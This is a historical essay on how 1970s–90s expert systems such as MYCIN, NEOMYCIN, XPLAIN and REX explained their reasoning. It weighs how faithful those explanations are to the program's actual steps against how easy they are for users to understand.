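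The world facts are a small sample of commonsense knowledge, and some are less obvious than the one about pregnancy. For example, a young man might be a military recruit living in crowded quarters, where disease spreads easily. MYCIN could not have worked this out itself, because it had no general understanding of men, armies or crowds, only the rules that somebody had thought to write. John McCarthy later criticised this limitation. MYCIN also had no labels to distinguish commonsense rules from specialists' discoveries, so it printed both in the same way.

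Some of MYCIN's medical rules had common sense hidden inside them. Rule 535 applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. It then gives weak evidence for *Diplococcus* (.3) and *E. coli* (.2). The medical connection is between alcoholism and the organisms. The rule checks age so that MYCIN will not ask whether a small child is an alcoholic, but a student could easily conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor.

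Rule 507 also contains a condition about age, and in that rule age really is evidence for *Neisseria*. The two conditions look alike on the screen. GUIDON could report both rules word for word, but it could not explain to a student what role age played in either.

MYCIN's rule writers might have written a separate rule that children are probably not alcoholics. Clancey recommended something like this, with a certainty factor to allow for exceptions. Looking back in 1993, he was less sure how much it would have achieved. MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was, with or without such a rule. A separate rule would at least have let an explanation program identify the age condition as a way to avoid a silly question, and leave it out of its explanations.

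### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey used a rule about steroids to work out what else MYCIN would need. In the consultation he prints, MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The user types WHY three times. MYCIN answers that if Smith is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed, and that if he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received steroids. It then prints Rule 543. Under this rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis and the only evidence is circumstantial, having received steroids is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) and *Pseudomonas* (.1).

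These answers accurately report how MYCIN would use the information, but the order of the reasoning is strange. Steroids weaken the immune system, yet MYCIN reasons from a healthy immune system to the absence of steroids, which can spare the physician a question. The user sees three "if-then" statements with no indication that the first two are shortcuts and the last is the medical point.

Clancey distinguished three kinds of knowledge around such a rule:

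- **Support** is the reason the rule is true. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- **Structure** is the set of categories that connects the rule to others. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
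- **Strategy** is the plan that leads a physician to think of the rule at a particular moment. Here the plan is to look for facts that would widen the range of possible diagnoses.

The same distinctions helped Clancey interpret what physicians told him. He describes how a physician might explain a decision not to prescribe tetracycline for a child. An answer about chelation gives support. If the physician says that age is one of the contraindications to consider, the answer concerns structure, and if the physician describes when and how to go through them, it concerns strategy. A physician who repeats that the child is too young has given the rule, the only one of these answers MYCIN could produce.

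### Why this question first?

Some of MYCIN's strategy was in its rules, but in a form the program could not explain. As Davis had warned, strategy could lie in the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 543 has MYCIN check that the infection is meningitis before it checks that the meningitis is bacterial. The order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but the rule's writers chose this order so that the program would settle the general diagnosis before the specific one.

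Clancey drew diagrams of the whole rule set to find out what its authors had intended. When he listed the main goals in the order in which MYCIN finally settled them, he found a sensible plan. The program determines whether there is an infection, then its type, then whether any cultures are contaminated, and so on down to particular bacteria. No single rule contained this plan, so no WHY answer could reveal it. Rewriting the rules later to make their purposes explicit took many hours with the authors.

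Below this level, MYCIN often had no plan. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, it tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. In one consultation, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, two throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen concerned the same organism, and a physician would normally have asked them together, but MYCIN asked three others in between.

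If a user asks why the question about crowding came before the one about alcoholism, the accurate answer is that the first comes from Rule 533 and the second from Rule 535. Clancey called the order of the rules "fixed, but completely arbitrary". This answer is completely faithful to the program's reasoning, and no amount of medical knowledge would make it more informative. Unlike in the tetracycline case, where a good reason existed but was missing from MYCIN, there was no clinical reason for the order, so any that a program gave would be false. The only honest way to give a better explanation was to change how the program chose its questions.

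### Bacteria that eat glucose

Clancey also found that people explaining rules to each other often move to a more general idea instead of a more detailed one. One MYCIN rule concludes that a patient with a white blood cell count below 2.5 may be infected with *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* or *Klebsiella*. Clancey explains that a low count means leukopenia, a shortage of white cells. This is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts are vulnerable to bacteria that already live in the body, including the three in the rule.

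MYCIN had almost none of this knowledge. It had no term for leukopenia, and none of its rules stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Yet the expansion is easy to follow because it connects a number to the familiar picture of an infection as an invasion the body must fight off. A more scientific account of how white cells work might help a beginner less.

A specialist similarly summarised a rule about protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The rule is a complicated table that divides protein levels into five ranges and gives certainty factors for several types of meningitis in each. The specialist first said that low protein suggests a viral infection and high protein suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. The specialist's most general explanation was "An infection in the meninges stimulates protein production." The meninges are the membranes that meningitis inflames.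 A student can remember this explanation much more easily than the table.

A familiar explanation can still be false. For a long time, medical students learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the cerebrospinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis rather than viral or fungal meningitis. The idea is easy to grasp because bacteria are living things, living things eat, and glucose is food. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited this explanation, though he still considered it a useful memory aid.

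The glucose story is a difficult case for anyone who judges explanations by whether they satisfy people. Students can understand it, and it leads them to a correct rule. But MYCIN did not use the story, so it does not describe the program's reasoning. It also does not justify the rule, because the real process is different. A student who believed it would still interpret ordinary test results as well as one who knew the real mechanism.

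The difference would matter in an unusual case. Knowing about discoloured teeth lets a physician work out when to ignore the tetracycline rule. A student who used the idea of how much bacteria eat to work out when low glucose might be misleading could easily get the wrong answer, and would have no warning because the false story feels as clear as a true one. Clancey's observation that explanations satisfy people when they connect to something familiar therefore describes well what makes an explanation intelligible, but builders who wanted sound explanations had to check the medicine separately.

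### Forty rules as steps of an infection

Clancey described a program that tried to give explanations that were both familiar and medically sound. Bacterial infections tend to follow the same sequence, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies there, and causes symptoms. The program restated the facts in each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as evidence for one or more of these steps.

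It first removed conditions that only described the context, such as the infection being meningitis, and conditions that only prevented pointless questions, such as the age condition in the alcoholism rule. In most rules this left one fact. When more than one remained, the extra conditions usually dealt with exceptions. For example, a certain type of rash suggests *Neisseria*, but not if the patient has leukaemia that could explain the rash.

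For the rule that connects alcoholism with *Diplococcus*, the program printed two sentences. The first explains that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, because the patient breathes in secretions. The second explains that an alcoholic is a compromised host and so susceptible to infection. These sentences are much clearer than Rule 535, and they no longer suggest that being over 17 causes meningitis.

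The reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the meninges. Clancey accepted this. He thought that a rule usually provides evidence for one step of an infection and that the reader fills in the rest from knowledge of how the body works. A reader without that knowledge would need a longer explanation, which this program did not provide.

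The two sentences also don't describe how MYCIN reached its conclusion. MYCIN checked the conditions of Rule 535 without using any information about secretions or lungs. The text justifies the rule well, but anyone who read it as a record of MYCIN's reasoning would be mistaken, like Southwick's driver reading about the petrol. A physician trying to learn why MYCIN had suggested *Diplococcus* for the wrong patient would still need to see the rule.

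### NEOMYCIN

For strategy, Clancey and his colleagues built a new program, NEOMYCIN, that followed a plan physicians would recognise, rather than writing better explanations of MYCIN's plan. The design was under way by the autumn of 1979. The following year, Clancey and Reed Letsinger began recording Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford for good teaching. Beckett often gave students advice that mentioned no particular disease. For example, he told them to start with general questions before focusing, and warned them against "leaving out the important things on top".

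NEOMYCIN put such advice into metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge. MYCIN also had some metarules, written by Davis, but they mixed strategy with medical knowledge. One made the program try rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods when it was investigating a pelvic abscess. The underlying principle is to consider common causes first, but the metarule didn't state it. NEOMYCIN's metarules used only general terms such as "unusual causes", and the program looked up the unusual causes of meningitis in a separate store of medical knowledge.

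*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how NEOMYCIN explained its reasoning. The program had 74 metarules grouped into 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and it recorded every task it started. In a sample session, the patient, Mary, has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks whether she has a fever, and the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asks whether she has been in hospital recently. It explains that it is looking generally into her medical history to complete its information, and that there are still general questions that could help.

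The user could also request an abstract version, which gave the general principle without mentioning Mary. Like MYCIN, NEOMYCIN answered by following a record of its own goals and rules. Its answers were easier to understand mainly because its goals were ones a physician might have. It could form a hypothesis from a few early findings, as the student with the 34-year-old patient had done, and then choose questions to test it.

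This partly revived Newell and Simon's aim of matching human thought, which the MYCIN team had given up. Clancey found some imitation useful, at least for teaching, because an accurate account of humanlike reasoning is more likely to make sense to a human. He suggested that much of physicians' reasoning was automatic and that the metarules described patterns in it. He did not claim that physicians consciously go through these general rules.

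NEOMYCIN's explanations showed that making more of a program explicit does not always help the user. Hasling and colleagues turned some low-level operations into tasks so that the program could explain them too. It could then accurately report that it was asking a question because it had been unable to work out the answer from its rules. The researchers admitted that most users would learn nothing from this and that the explanation should move on to a higher task. They also found in trials that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. For example, knowing that a physician considers unusual causes is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what those causes are.

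Knowing a general diagnostic strategy has some use, though. When Beckett presented cases to Clancey, who was not a physician, Clancey often lacked the medical facts. But he knew to consider the common and the serious causes of a condition, so he could ask what they were.

Clancey and his colleagues did much less work on support in NEOMYCIN. They concentrated on strategy and structure, partly because these seemed limited enough to study thoroughly. When Clancey interviewed physicians, he tried to steer them away from what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it was asking about a fever, but it had no general answer to the question about tetracycline that puzzled him in 1975. William Swartout's XPLAIN, from the same period, dealt with justification more directly.

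### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993, Clancey had changed his mind about what a justification is. In his notes on the 1983 article, he wrote that his group had thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why a model's builders wrote it as they did, including what was wrong with the previous version. He added in the abstract that such accounts do not prove a rule correct, but he valued them for helping people later interpret and improve the rule.

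The tetracycline rule shows both the appeal of this change and its limits. A student is right to want to know what the drug does to growing teeth, and that effect does not depend on who wrote the rule. But the effect alone does not determine the exact age in the rule, which Clancey gave as 8 in the 1983 article and as 7 in his accounts of 1986 and 1993. To judge whether a cutoff is sensible, a physician would want to know how the rule was designed, including who chose the cutoff, what evidence they had and which other drugs were available.

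Clancey still stood by the distinction between strategy, structure and support, but he withdrew the claim that NEOMYCIN's strategy was independent of any subject and called it "domain-general" instead. He mainly criticized the idea that engineers copied knowledge from experts' heads into rules, which programs then delivered to students. On this view, an explanation only had to pass on what the experts knew. That left out how physicians disagree about a classification of diseases, what the classification glosses over, and when it becomes misleading. He thought students should also learn these things.

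Clancey wrote that if he had seen it this way in 1975, he would have started, before building GUIDON, by giving students the original MYCIN and some cases it handled well. He would then have challenged them to find patients in the clinic it could not handle, and to explain why it failed.

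## Could a program justify its own steps?

Nobody had put the reasons for MYCIN's rules into the program because it could run without them, so Clancey had to ask specialists for them afterwards. William Swartout found the same gap at MIT in a program that advised physicians about a heart drug. His first explanation facility translated the program's steps into English, much as MYCIN's had. Programmers think about the reasons for a step while they are writing it, so Swartout built a second program, XPLAIN, to write the advice program and record why it wrote each part.

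### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Digitalis drugs strengthen and steady the heartbeat, but they are hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and patients vary widely. Gorry, who had asked in 1972 for programs that could identify their steps, developed a program with Silverman and Pauker to advise on the drugs' use. According to their 1978 paper, *Capturing clinical expertise*, the program builds a model of the individual patient to set the dose, then revises its advice based on the patient's response.

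In *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, Swartout (1977) describes a version of the program that could explain itself in English. He tried to make each procedure correspond to one idea a physician would recognise, so that a fairly literal translation of the code would make sense. The program could translate its code to describe a method in general, or its execution trace to describe what it had done for one patient.

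Swartout (1983) reproduces some of these explanations in *XPLAIN* to show what was wrong with them. One concerns blood calcium, because a high level makes digitalis more dangerous. When the advisor asks for the level and the physician types "why?", it replies that its top goal is to begin therapy, that one step is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. If the physician asks how this check works, the program answers that if the level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, it sets "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" (high blood calcium) to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to its list of reasons for a reduction.

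Both answers are accurate, but neither mentions what calcium does to the heart, because the program did not contain that fact. The second answer also doesn't plainly state that the dose will go down.

The trace was also cluttered with record-keeping. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program reported four steps, and only one of them set a number that would affect the dose. The other three added the disease to internal lists or removed it from them. A physician would keep track of such things without thinking, but the program needed explicit instructions, and a faithful translation included them all.

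In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the advisor and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports three kinds of questions. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated its target amount of drug in the body, and the existing explanation facility could answer those. Others were about what the program's own questions meant. For example, one user wasn't sure whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable". The third kind were requests for justification. When a user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to answer himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

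He could have typed that sentence into the program. The 1977 version already did this in places, adding a stored sentence to the translated goals. Swartout came to see three problems with such "canned text". First, programmers can change the code and leave the sentence as it was, which is why Moore and Paris later ruled out both prewritten text and fill-in-the-blank templates. Second, programmers have to foresee every question. Third, the program can't use the sentence to draw an analogy or give the same point in more or less detail, because it has no representation of what the sentence means.

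### How XPLAIN wrote the advisor

Swartout compared the old advisor to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out well, but the cook can't explain why the recipe calls for it. XPLAIN instead started from the knowledge a recipe's author would have, which it kept in two separate stores.

The domain model contains facts about cause and effect like those medical students learn in class. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model does not include what to do about these effects.

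The domain principles are general methods that provide advice on what to do. One of them expresses the common-sense idea that a patient should get less of a drug if something about the patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. This principle has a goal (anticipate drug toxicity), a pattern to look for in the model, and a method with blanks to fill in.

An automatic programmer called the Writer combines the two. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It then proceeds as follows:

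1. It selects the principle whose goal fits best, in this case the one about drug toxicity.
2. It searches the model for any finding that causes a dangerous change which more digitalis would also cause. Calcium and potassium both qualify, because each can lead to fibrillation through automaticity. Extra conditions stop it from matching digitalis with itself or counting a finding twice.
3. It fills in the method once for each match. If calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis, and otherwise maintain it. The same goes for low potassium.
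4. It treats "determine whether calcium is high" and "reduce the dose" as new goals, and continues until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

The Writer also has to decide what the advisor should do if a patient has both problems. It consults the model to check that neither causes the other, since two reductions for a single underlying problem would be too many. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. If so, it arranges the reductions in sequence, so that the second starts from the dose left by the first. It then requires both to work by multiplication, because repeated subtraction might produce a negative dose. In Swartout's example, a patient's calcium is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8:

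0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

The Writer produces a refinement structure, a tree showing how each goal led to more specific ones. XPLAIN stores this tree along with the principle used at each point and the facts that matched. Like MYCIN's history tree, this record is a trace, but it shows how the Writer wrote the program, whereas MYCIN's tree recorded one consultation.

### The old answer and the new one

If a physician types "why?" when the advisor asks for the potassium level, the advisor first states its current goal, anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then explains that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system reduces the dose if it finds low potassium. When the next question is about calcium, the reply is shorter and compares calcium with potassium, because the program has kept track of what it has already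 explained.

XPLAIN built these answers from the tree. It found the goal above the current step, filled in the pattern with the facts that matched, and added the action. To keep bookkeeping out of the answers, Swartout marked certain steps in the general methods as of interest only to programmers. The Writer copied the marks along with the steps, so physicians did not see the marked steps, but somebody maintaining the program still could.

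The tree also let XPLAIN describe a method at a more general level than the code preserved. When asked how it checked sensitivities, the old advisor printed seven lines, six of which repeated "I check sensitivity due to" with a different condition each time. XPLAIN could state the principle once and then list the findings it covered. Its English generator was quite simple, and Swartout attributed most of the improvement to the stored reasons.

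Supplying reasons also exposed a mistake in the old advisor. It treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, and its trace reported this accurately. But when Swartout and his colleagues tried to put myxedema into the new model, it did not add to the other sensitivities in the way the Writer required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis. The drug builds up, but the patient is not more sensitive to it, so the disease belonged in a different part of the calculation.

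### Are these the program's own reasons?

When the finished advisor runs, it compares the calcium level with 11 and, if the level is higher, multiplies the dose by 0.8. It does not work through automaticity and fibrillation for that patient, so automaticity may not really be the program's reason for reducing the dose.

There is a good case that XPLAIN's reasons are accurate about the program's reasoning. The Writer added the calcium check because it found that causal link, and if a specialist deleted the link and ran the Writer again, the check would disappear. The note that Clancey stored beside MYCIN's rule about burns had no such connection with the program, so reversing its meaning would not have changed any conclusions. XPLAIN's reasons also fit Moore and Paris's definition of fidelity, under which an explanation must "accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning". The causal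 model is part of the system's knowledge if the system includes the Writer.

However, the reason explains why the program contains the step, and it has no influence after the Writer has finished. A physician who knows the reason for the tetracycline rule can tell when to break it. The digitalis advisor can't use its knowledge of automaticity this way, because by then it has only the threshold and the multiplier. XPLAIN's answer accurately describes the program's design, but a physician could easily take it as evidence that the program had considered this patient's heart rhythm.

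An explanation of this kind also does not show that the medical knowledge behind it is correct. If a specialist enters a false causal link, the Writer will produce a bad check and an explanation that matches it. A reader at least has a chance to notice the false link, which the old advisor would never have displayed.

The justifications also don't cover the program's numerical constants. Swartout gave the causal links no numerical weights, and when the Writer needed a constant it asked the developer. The old advisor's threshold and multiplier for calcium were 10 and 0.75, and the new one's were 11 and 0.8, but the model gives no reason to prefer either pair. The new advisor scores signs of poisoning by adding four times the score for highly specific signs, twice the score for moderately specific ones, and the score for the rest. XPLAIN could print this formula with every term labelled, but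 could not justify the 4 or the 2. A physician also couldn't ask why a patient with two problems gets two reductions. The Writer had checked this against the model, but Swartout had not given the explanation routines a way to report such checks, and he acknowledged that the question was a medical one.

### Explaining in a conversation

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he, Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris and others developed Explainable Expert Systems, a framework for building programs in the same general way. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the framework with an advisor for Lisp programmers. The advisor recommends, for example, replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETQ works only with simple variables, while SETF works with many kinds of storage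 location.

A conventional expert system would have contained a rule to replace SETQ with SETF. In the new framework, the program writer derives this advice from the principle that to improve some quality of a program, one should apply transformations that improve that quality. The user has chosen maintainability, but the program writer has no plan for applying "transformations that enhance maintainability". It therefore uses definitions from its domain model to restate the goal as applying transformations that replace a command with one of more general use. It then lists the transformations that fit, including SETQ to SETF, and records each restatement. Paris admits that some programmers would dispute that SETF makes a program easier to maintain, but they can now see the claim they disagree with, which a rule alone would not have shown them.

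Even when a program had its reasons available, its designers had to decide how to present them. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) reviewed the field and found that edited traces helped with debugging but were of limited value to most users, and that researchers were turning to dialogue. Moore and Paris's requirements reflect this change. Besides fidelity, naturalness and sensitivity, they wanted an explanation facility to answer follow-up questions (responsiveness) and to have several strategies for answering the same question (flexibility). They also wanted it to draw on several sources of knowledge, including definitions of terms and the record of a run, and to accept new kinds of question, work in different subjects, and learn from experience with users.

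In Paris's sample conversation, the user responds to the advice about SETF with "Why?". The program answers that it is trying to make the user's code more maintainable and that the SETQ-to-SETF transformation does this. The user asks "Why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to a higher goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability. Most people would be asking about the last thing they were told, so the program instead explains why SETF is more maintainable. Its answer uses the term "generalized variable". The user asks what that is, receives a definition, and types "Huh?". The program then gives two examples.

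The program can do this because it plans its explanations and keeps the plans. It treats an explanation as a way to achieve a goal, such as persuading the user to make a change, and searches a library of strategies that Moore and her colleagues had derived from explanations people gave each other. For the first "Why?", it selects a strategy that links the change to something the user wants. The record of the program's design contains six goals that the change serves, ranging from applying this one transformation to improving the user's program in general. The program infers that the user shares two of them and chooses the more specific, maintainability. The answer leaves out other true reasons for the change, but the reason it gives comes from the design record.

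The program in Moore and Swartout's *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989) records the goals of each reply, the plans it used to achieve them, and any assumptions it made. When the user types "Huh?", the program checks this record, finds that it has just tried a definition, and tries examples instead. Vague questions were still hard to interpret, and in *Pointing* (1990) Moore and Swartout proposed letting users point to the part of an explanation they wanted clarified. The program could identify that part because it had recorded how it composed the text.

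This makes explanations somewhat easier to understand while keeping them faithful to the program's reasoning. The program still takes the content from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, but selects, orders and words it to suit the user. But it can't supply a familiar reason that its knowledge lacks. If the model had lacked the relation between simple and generalized variables, a better conversation would only have helped the user find the gap sooner.

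### Which causes to mention

A causal model may contain far more steps than anyone wants to hear. Davis had let MYCIN's users control the level of detail by adding a number to WHY, but *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) reports that people seldom did so. Wallis and Shortliffe thought the program should choose the level itself, and they built a prototype that took account of the user's knowledge.

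Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the system's builder scored each concept separately for complexity and importance. The program mentioned a concept if its complexity was between the user's expertise and a ceiling, normally two points above that expertise. It also mentioned any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, and it always included both ends of the causal chain. In Wallis and Shortliffe's example, the chain runs from hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the glands that regulate calcium, to kidney stones.

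| Concept in the causal chain | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at expertise 3 | Mentioned at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Elevated cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| Increased osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Increased urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
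| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The program tells a user at level 3 that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. If that user asks for more detail, the program raises the complexity ceiling by two points and adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. At level 6, high blood calcium is too simple to include on complexity alone, but the program keeps it because it is important.

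The shortened chain is still true, and the program can restore the missing steps on request. But the shortening depends on a crude model of the user. The prototype rated everything a user knew with a single number, even though a heart specialist may know little about glands. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different parts of the subject, and hoped that a later program could work out the complexity and importance scores itself.

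The prototype sometimes explained a conclusion in the opposite direction from its inference. One rule inferred from bilirubin compounds in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells were breaking down. When asked why, the program described how the breakdown of blood cells leads to bilirubin in the fluid. It then listed other possible causes of the bilirubin, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, to explain why the inference was uncertain. It took the list from its causal rules, but the description of the mechanism was a stored sentence because the builder had chosen not to represent the intermediate steps.

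As in XPLAIN, the causal knowledge supported the connection but not the number attached to it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a cause once somebody has observed its effect:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(effect)

Calculating P(effect) requires knowing how common each possible cause is and how often it produces the effect. Wallis and Shortliffe noted that these figures were usually unavailable in medicine and varied from place to place, so they preferred to ask an expert how strong the rule was.

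### What the reasons cost

Swartout first planned to write the record of the program's design by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too difficult. He changed his mind when he saw how much knowledge good explanations needed. Once he had represented that knowledge well enough to explain a program, getting the Writer to produce the program was comparatively easy. He also considered a system that would work out the reasons behind an existing program, but concluded that it would need much the same knowledge and might find several plausible interpretations of the same code.

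Most of the effort therefore went into deciding how to represent the medical knowledge. Swartout rebuilt only parts of the digitalis advisor. He had not yet added the routines for judging whether the patient was improving or the model of how the body removes the drug, though he foresaw no major conceptual difficulty. He also left aside some standard problems of automatic programming, such as choosing between alternative designs and recovering from dead ends. Developers could write difficult parts by hand and XPLAIN would translate them into English, but explanations produced only by translating code would have the same gaps as before.

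Some of this work could be reused. The principle for anticipating digitalis toxicity would work for other drugs if someone supplied a new causal model, and Moore and Paris used many of their explanation strategies in several subjects. Changing the model would also change both the program and its explanations. Paris therefore claimed that explanations in the later framework were always accurate. But she also called capturing the whole rationale for a system "a daunting task", and described the team's systems as "demonstration-size". They included prototypes for diagnosing computer network faults and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care.

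Swartout saw that teachers sometimes begin with a "white lie", a simplified account that is wrong but helps the student understand the correct one later, and that XPLAIN could not do this. An early version of the digitalis advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version made the reduction depend on how low the potassium was. Swartout suggested keeping the early version so that the program could explain it first and then describe what had changed. Other researchers went further with reconstructive explanation, in which a program composes an argument for its answer separately from the steps that produced it.

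## Should an explanation depart from the steps the program took?

Davis built MYCIN's explanations as recaps of the program's actions, but he observed in his 1980 chapter that a person's account of how they solved a complex problem may be quite different from a review of what they did. People often do more than leave out the dead ends and details, because solving a problem can give them a new view of it that lets them explain the solution much more briefly. A program could do something similar if its builders separated explanation from control flow, the order in which the program carries out its steps. Davis expected this to allow a wider variety of explanations but to be harder, because a recap needs only a record of the steps, while a separate explanation needs some other basis.

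*The line of reasoning versus the line of explanation*, a 1988 workshop paper by Cécile Paris, Michael Wick and William Thompson, distinguishes how a program reaches its answer (the line of reasoning) from how it presents that answer to a person (the line of explanation). MYCIN's explanations followed its line of reasoning, though they sometimes skipped steps. Weiner's BLAH, from 1980, went a little further in separating the two. According to Southwick, it divided its knowledge into a system's view and a user's view, so that it could reason with one and explain with the other.

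Wick and Thompson's *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) treats explaining an answer as a complex problem in its own right. Their longer article, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), argues that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they offered little more than a trace of the program's steps. Wick and Thompson argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject.

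### How REX builds an explanation

Wick and Thompson put this into practice in REX, a separate program that worked alongside an expert system. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. The expert system first solved the case by itself. It then gave REX "reasoning cues", which were the facts it had used and the conclusions it had drawn. A set of constraints determined which of these cues REX could use.

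REX also had two bodies of knowledge of its own. The first, the knowledge specification, described in general terms how to move from one hypothesis to another in the subject. A systematic review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), compares this specification to a textbook's representation of the subject. Each move required certain cues and goals, so only some moves were available in a given case. The second contained scripts for using these moves in an explanation.

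REX searched backward from the expert system's conclusion. It looked for an available move that led to the conclusion, then for one that led to the hypothesis before it, and so on until it reached the "empty hypothesis", where nothing had yet been proposed. It then put the moves in order from data to conclusion and arranged each one as a story with a setting, theme, plot and resolution. This format came from a model of how people remember stories. Finally, REX filled in an English template.

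Southwick's car, with some invented details, can illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose a program tries its rules in numerical order and concludes that the fuel filter is clogged. An explainer like REX receives that conclusion and the facts about the car, and has a textbook description of how engines get fuel.

| Step | The program's trace | A reconstructed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 4 fails because the battery is charged | The engine spluttered before it died |
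| 2 | Rule 9 fails because the starter motor works | An engine splutters when it gets too little petrol |
| 3 | Rule 12 succeeds: the engine spluttered, so the filter may be clogged | There was petrol in the tank, so something was probably blocking it |
| 4 | The program reports a clogged filter | A clogged filter would block the petrol |

The facts and the diagnosis in the right-hand column come from the program, but it never made the connections between them.

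The designer can tighten or loosen the link to the original reasoning by changing what each move requires. If the facts about the car are enough to make a move available, the explainer can take any route the textbook allows. In a stricter design, the explanation could include a fault in the fuel supply only if the expert system had concluded there was one. The filter also affects the link, because a cue it withholds cannot make any move available.

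Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, was willing to let an explanation depart far from the program's steps. He suggested that if the expert system's strategy was too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute one that was easier to understand. The user would then read about a different way of solving the problem that gives the same answer.

### A convincing argument for a bad rule

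A reconstructed explanation can persuade people without being true of the program. Suppose somebody entered Rule 12 incorrectly, so that it diagnoses a clogged filter whenever the car is blue. The driver's car is blue, and its filter happens to be clogged. A trace would show the absurd rule, but the reconstructed explanation would be the same as before, because the facts and the diagnosis are the same. Even if the cues included the car's colour, no step in a textbook account of engines would use it.

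The explanation is a sound argument for a correct diagnosis, so this driver is not harmed. But the driver now trusts the program more than it deserves, and nobody has a reason to correct the rule before the next blue car arrives. Davis put accuracy first to prevent this, and Moore and Paris required fidelity partly for the same reason. Researchers now raise a similar objection when a language model writes out reasoning that did not produce its answer.

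REX's constraints can catch a conclusion that the facts don't support, but they are much less useful when a bad rule produces a plausible one. If the next blue car has a flat battery and never spluttered, the explainer may find no way to get from the facts to a clogged filter, and its failure to explain the diagnosis would be a warning. But if the car spluttered because of worn spark plugs, the explainer could give the same argument about petrol even though the diagnosis is wrong.

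Southwick worried that an explanation might make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they needed to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether users could act on the conclusion or refute it. Lacave and Díez (2004) similarly wrote in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users could not reject a system's recommendation when it was wrong.

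By this test, the reconstructed explanation has an advantage over the trace. A driver can check whether petrol is reaching the carburettor, and if it is, the argument fails. A driver who reads only that spluttering suggests a clogged filter has nothing comparable to check. But someone deciding whether to trust the program on other cars needs to see its rules, and the reconstructed explanation does not show them.

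### What human experts do

Wick defended reconstruction by comparing it with human explanation. Experts often cannot remember the details of how they solved a problem. When asked, they build a connected account from the parts they remember and other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick thought this freedom to reconstruct might be part of why human explanations are so good. He described the explainer's task as "reconstructing plausible connections between observed elements" of the program's reasoning. On this view, the observed elements keep the explanation tied to what the program did.

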